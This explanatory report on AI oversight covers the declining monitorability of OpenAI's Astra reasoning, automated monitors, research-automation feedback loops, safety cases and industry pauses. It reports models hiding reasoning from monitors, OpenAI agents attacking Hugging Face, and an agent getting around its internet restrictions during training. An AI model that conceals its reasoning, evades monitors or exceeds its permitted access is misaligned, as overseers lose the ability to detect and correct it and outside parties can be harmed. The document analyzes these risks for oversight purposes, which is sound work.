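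The trade publication Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9 per cent on a measure of control over its written reasoning, up from 16.1 per cent for Sol. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the decline in monitorability appeared across most output lengths and did not depend on pressure from testers. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's system card, the technical document released with the model, as reporting decreases in its standard evaluations. The post predicts that within a year this kind of monitoring will very probably no longer be able to do its present job.

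OpenAI stresses that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that instruct the model to evade. It also found Astra better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

That comparison is harder to interpret if the flags came from monitors that read the model's reasoning. Suppose Sol misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitors caught 90. If they flagged Astra 45 times, it may have misbehaved 50 times with the same detection rate, or 90 times with half of the cases caught. The count alone doesn't show which is true, but Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, which makes the first explanation more likely.

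OpenAI calls alignment its primary protection and monitoring "an additional layer of protection". The value of monitoring depends on whether it would fail when alignment does. Monitors might still catch an honest mistake, because the model would have no reason to hide it. But a model that misbehaved on purpose might also conceal its reasoning, and the same misalignment would then defeat both protections.

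OpenAI's Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. Such a standard would limit how far developers could weaken this safeguard to gain efficiency.

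### Margins, limits and periodic tests

Most of these results are counts of failures, and few show how much further conditions could change before a safeguard failed, which is what engineers call a margin.

| What changes | What researchers measure | Warning before failure |
|---|---|---|
| A task grows longer | Share of a budget invested against the goal | Some, if drift is gradual |
| The topic becomes emotional or philosophical | Position on the Assistant Axis | Yes, but only a rough one |
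| Software summarises the history | Whether the agent breaks a rule | None, unless someone checks the summary |
| Developers fine-tune the weights | Share of harmful requests that succeed | None from a single test |
| A more capable model arrives | How much its reasoning reveals to monitors | Some, if developers compare successive models |

Even the continuous measurements have no agreed danger point comparable to the power level at which a reactor's shutdown system must act. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds no accepted criterion for goal drift and describes the proposed measures as early and unstandardised.

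An operating limit for a model could be a maximum task length, a ban on continuing another agent's work without a fresh start, or a list of tools it may use. The evidence on persona drift suggests that a limit on length alone would be crude, because one message can affect drift more than the ten before it. In August 2026, OpenAI applied a different kind of limit when it paused many workloads involving Astra until they met stricter security requirements. This restricted where the model could run without changing the model.

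AI developers also have a partial equivalent of periodic tests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares three developers' policies, which typically call for evaluations during training and before and after deployment. The policies also set conditions for halting if protections are insufficient. OpenAI repeats earlier attacks on new models to check that the old defences still hold, and requires an alignment evaluation before staff can use a model internally.

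Unlike a valve, which can corrode between inspections, a model with fixed weights stays the same until somebody changes it or its surroundings, so a fixed schedule is a poor guide to when such tests are due. A new test is due whenever developers alter the weights, the instructions, the tools or the software that summarises the history, and whenever people start using the model in a new way. The test also has to cover the conditions in which failures could occur. For example, a set of single questions cannot reveal a failure that appears only after 200 messages.

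Developers could set out these limits and tests in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces the idea to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to justify developing a system as well as deploying it, and counted training and fine-tuning as development. This matters for models that take real actions during training, because they can do damage before they are released.

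A safety case for a training run would have to account for changes in the model during the run. An evaluation may no longer apply after a few more days of training, so the developer would need to specify how much further training each result covers and which measurement would lead it to stop the run. If the argument relied on reading the model's reasoning, the developer would also have to keep testing whether that reasoning still revealed misbehaviour. Evidence from GPT-5.6 Sol could not have supported that part of the argument for Astra, even if the monitors had worked exactly as before.

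## AI that speeds up AI research, and the brakes on it

Each new model needs new safety tests, so the time available for testing depends on how quickly one model follows another. AI may be shortening that time. Language models now write code, run experiments and analyse results at the companies that build them. Better models can do more of this work, which may bring the next models sooner. Many people call this loop recursive self-improvement. METR (2026) points out that some use the term for any such feedback, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth accelerate or continue without people.

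### The threshold for acceleration

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, express the strength of the loop as a number r, which is how many times software capability doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. If R is the research effort so far and S the capability, then S = R^r in suitable units. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that better software adds research effort in proportion. Then

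dR/dt = S = R^r.

Each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Fourth doubling | Seventh doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 24 months | 48 months | 35 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 6 months | 3 months | 4.4 years |

With r at 1.5, the equation gives infinite capability in less than five years, so it must stop being accurate before then. With r at 0.75, capability still grows a thousandfold, but its growth rate falls. A reactor's power, by contrast, dies away below the threshold.

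Diminishing returns are already part of r, because r is low when good ideas become hard to find. Other limits appear as the loop speeds up. Suppose people spend 20 per cent of a project's time reviewing code, and AI makes everything else ten times faster. The project then takes 28 per cent of its former time, and it can't become more than five times faster unless review speeds up too. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has already become the constraint at Anthropic.

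Computing power is another limit, because researchers need it to run the experiments that test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also shows how rapid progress can stall when AI improves only part of the process. If two necessary stages of training each use half the computing power and AI improves only one, overall efficiency can at most double. The paper cites evidence that past improvements in algorithms helped large training runs more than small ones, so better algorithms may achieve little without more chips.

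*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes the loop with a reproduction number much like a reactor's k. This number is the extra research productivity that a gain in capability brings, divided by the rate at which further progress becomes harder. When it is above 1, a small gain grows from one generation of models to the next. In the paper's basic model, more chips or staff speed up research but do not change whether the number is above 1, so fast progress does not prove that the loop is self-amplifying. When the number is just above 1, amplification is too slow to distinguish from ordinary progress.

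The time needed to develop a successor model limits how fast the loop can run, much as delayed neutrons slow a reactor's chain reaction. However much research a company does, a gain can grow no faster than ln(ℛ)/τ, where ℛ is the reproduction number and τ is the length of the development cycle. With ℛ at 1.5 and a six-month cycle, a gain takes at least 10 months to double. With a one-month cycle, it could double in less than two months, which would leave much less time to apply a brake.

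### Measurements inside the companies

The best-known measurement of the loop is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, a prototype the company published in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude at least collaborates, which means it does large parts of a task under close direction. It is not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

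IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic measured the automation of its AI research and development. Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from a sample of July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of automation. Anthropic was therefore relying on Claude to judge Claude's contribution, and both models could make the same mistakes.

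Even an accurate index would not measure how much faster research has become. If the work Claude leads used to take 26 per cent of research time and now took none, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with the rest would add to that, but the index does not measure how much. The rise from 1 to 26 per cent may also exaggerate the change, since a small improvement can move many tasks from one level to the next.

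Anthropic's own estimate of the speed-up is more modest. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in its August risk report the company judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. In April, Anthropic staff surveyed for a system card had put their productivity gain at about fourfold. Both estimates could be right, because an engineer who writes code four times faster still has to wait for experiments and reviews. But people may also overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey cited there provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. The reviewers also objected that the report's argument overlooked how much research could accelerate before AI fully automated it.

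OpenAI's researchers are also using much more AI. In a company chart reproduced by Willison (2026), the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Greater use of AI doesn't necessarily lead to more discoveries, however.

An outside test by METR gives some idea of what AI agents can discover by themselves. It used a public contest to see who can train a small language model fastest, in which people had already made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six AI models, starting from a record set in March 2026 and each allowed to spend up to $10,000, made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares agents to robots that pick only the low-hanging fruit. By that account, agents would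 do better on code that people have improved less, but their gains would soon run out.

### How close the loop is to the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether the loop can sustain its own acceleration. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The loop sustains itself if

(return to research) × (research gain per point) × 6.5 > 1.

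The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Both are assumed to triple every year, so the return is 1. Models gain 6.5 points when computing power, or equivalently algorithmic efficiency, rises by a factor of e. Each additional point therefore has to make research at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, more productive.

The analysis used the staff's fourfold estimate as the actual gain, though it described that estimate as very likely too high. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. The analysis concluded that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but seems to be getting stronger.

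The conclusion is sensitive to its inputs. If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year, as one cited estimate suggests, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent. If research effort grew fivefold a year instead of threefold, the threshold would rise to about 23 per cent. The estimated gain is just as uncertain. A twofold speed-up would mean about 4 per cent per point, but if the full fourfold gain came from the last 8 points, the recent figure would be 19 per cent per point. The loop is still most likely below the threshold, because the fourfold figure is probably too high, but the margin could be small.

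In the METR note, two of the paper's authors said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, attribute the disagreement among experts mainly to flawed data and models. Better data might not give much warning, though. CSET's workshop report *When AI Builds AI* concludes that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

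### Yudkowsky and Soares's reactor argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that an AI far more capable than people would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like current methods. They compare the problem to controlling a nuclear reactor, where a self-amplifying process can move faster than people can react and the margin for error is narrow. In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the book's online material, they add that nobody understands AI nearly as well as Fermi understood the chain reaction.

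In an imagined dialogue on the same page, one character says that every self-reinforcing process eventually reaches a limit. The other replies that a bullet's speed is also limited, but the limit is too high to help anyone. The first points out that scientists cannot agree on where the danger begins, and the other answers that this is a reason for more caution. Both replies are sound, and the one about caution applies directly to Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, because plausible inputs can put the loop on either side of the threshold.

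Yudkowsky and Soares admit that Fermi could have been wrong. The physicists who ran the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test did not know that lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients, would react, and the yield was three times what they expected. But Fermi's team also measured the pile as it grew and had rods ready to stop the reaction. Incomplete understanding may therefore be tolerable if developers can approach the threshold in small steps, measure how close they are and stop in time. AI developers do not have a measurement as reliable as the team's neutron counts, and a new model can be a large step.

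Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objects that historical analogies can mislead, especially for a technology without a clear precedent. He notes that nuclear weapons developed from lethal explosives, whereas AI had so far developed mostly from fairly harmless chat assistants. That point has weakened since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

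Kraus's stronger objection is to the idea of a sudden break. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI weak enough to test safely operates under different conditions from one that could kill everyone, so methods that worked on the first may fail on the second. Kraus replies that if capabilities grow gradually, developers could use each generation to make the next one safer. Who is right depends partly on the research loop, since a loop well above its threshold could make the steps between tested models much larger, while one below it would leave more time between models.

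The comparison with a reactor also combines two hazards, accelerating progress and models with dangerous goals. Staying below the research loop's threshold would prevent the acceleration and give people more time to discover dangerous goals. But a model developed slowly can still have such goals, and the extra time would not make them any safer. An earlier forum essay, *AI Risk in Terms of Unstable Nuclear Software*, puts more weight on dangerous goals than on speed. It argues that reactor engineers work from established theory and test every component, while AI developers cannot inspect or reliably correct what training produces.

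### AI labour for safety

If AI speeds up research on capabilities, it might also speed up research on safety. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this case in *AI for AI Safety* (2025). He describes a period in which AI systems are capable enough to help greatly with safety but not yet able to overpower people and their defences. He argues that developers should use that period to improve safety methods and tests, and may have to restrain capabilities to make it last.

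Like the rebuttals in AI debate, this compensator becomes stronger as models improve, but it helps with some steps more than others. Suppose a safety check needs six months of human work. If capability doubles every 12 months, it grows by half a doubling during the check, but if AI shortens the doubling time to three months, it doubles twice. Safety work therefore falls behind unless AI can speed up the checking too, in which case people have to trust the AI that does it.

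In Kraus's account, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI could help people see what happens inside a model, but say that seeing a problem is not the same as fixing it. They think an AI able to solve alignment by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people could not tell its good solutions from its bad ones. Kraus thinks it is hard to rule out that near-future systems could contribute useful ideas without being that dangerous. Carlsmith's *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025) treats evaluating AI-produced alignment research, and possible sabotage by the AI, as central difficulties. If the same model works on both capabilities and safety, a hidden flaw in it could corrupt the safety work while the capabilities work continues.

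Anthropic already depends on AI to supervise AI. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor checked every action in advance and, over more than a billion decisions, blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reached a person. No human team could read that much, but the low blocking rate is as ambiguous as the low number of flags for GPT-6 Astra.

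It is harder to measure how much research effort goes to safety. In one week in July, safety work used about 6 per cent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12 per cent of the part used for AI-driven research. According to IT之家, the company cautions that safety research often needs less computing power than training leading models, so these shares do not directly measure effort. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, and whether oversight keeps pace.

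### Pauses and proposals to slow down

A pause acts on the loop from outside. OpenAI's first pause of 2026 followed the 11–13 July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused one kind of reward-based training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

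On 20 September, an agent in another training run got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools.

These pauses were fast enough for a research loop whose cycle lasts months, but far too slow to stop a three-day attack. The August pause left other training untouched, whereas the September one also covered the use of existing models, which could otherwise have kept speeding up research. OpenAI decided when to resume both times, although every week of delay could cost it revenue and help its competitors. OpenAI's pauses had no equivalent of the Canadian rule against interrupting a reactor's automatic shutdown.

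Anthropic's pause was narrower. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company says it halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic, too, could decide on its own to lift the pause.

In June, Anthropic had argued that a pause by one company alone would only change who was ahead. Burtsev's model suggests that this depends on how much the companies learn from one another. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's. Together they reach 1.1, which is above the threshold. If one stops and shares nothing new, the other falls back to 0.7. But if each reached 1.1 by itself, one company's loop would keep accelerating after the other paused.

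Anthropic proposed a system that would let companies in several countries slow down or pause together and verify that the others had done so. In July, about 1,337 employees of AI companies signed a related letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included chief scientists and company founders, who have some power over their own laboratories. But the letter was not binding, and governments and companies still have to develop the tools.

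The political response was divided. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for regulation and a broader slowdown. President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that companies would pace themselves, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta favoured independent evaluators. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own staff. This would let the evaluators check whether a pause was real or overdue, but would not by itself let them impose one.

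Local opposition to data centres is already a brake that AI companies cannot simply switch off. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that this opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. Cancellations limit future computing power, which the research loop may need to keep accelerating. But they don't affect chips that are already running, and their effect on research may take years to appear.
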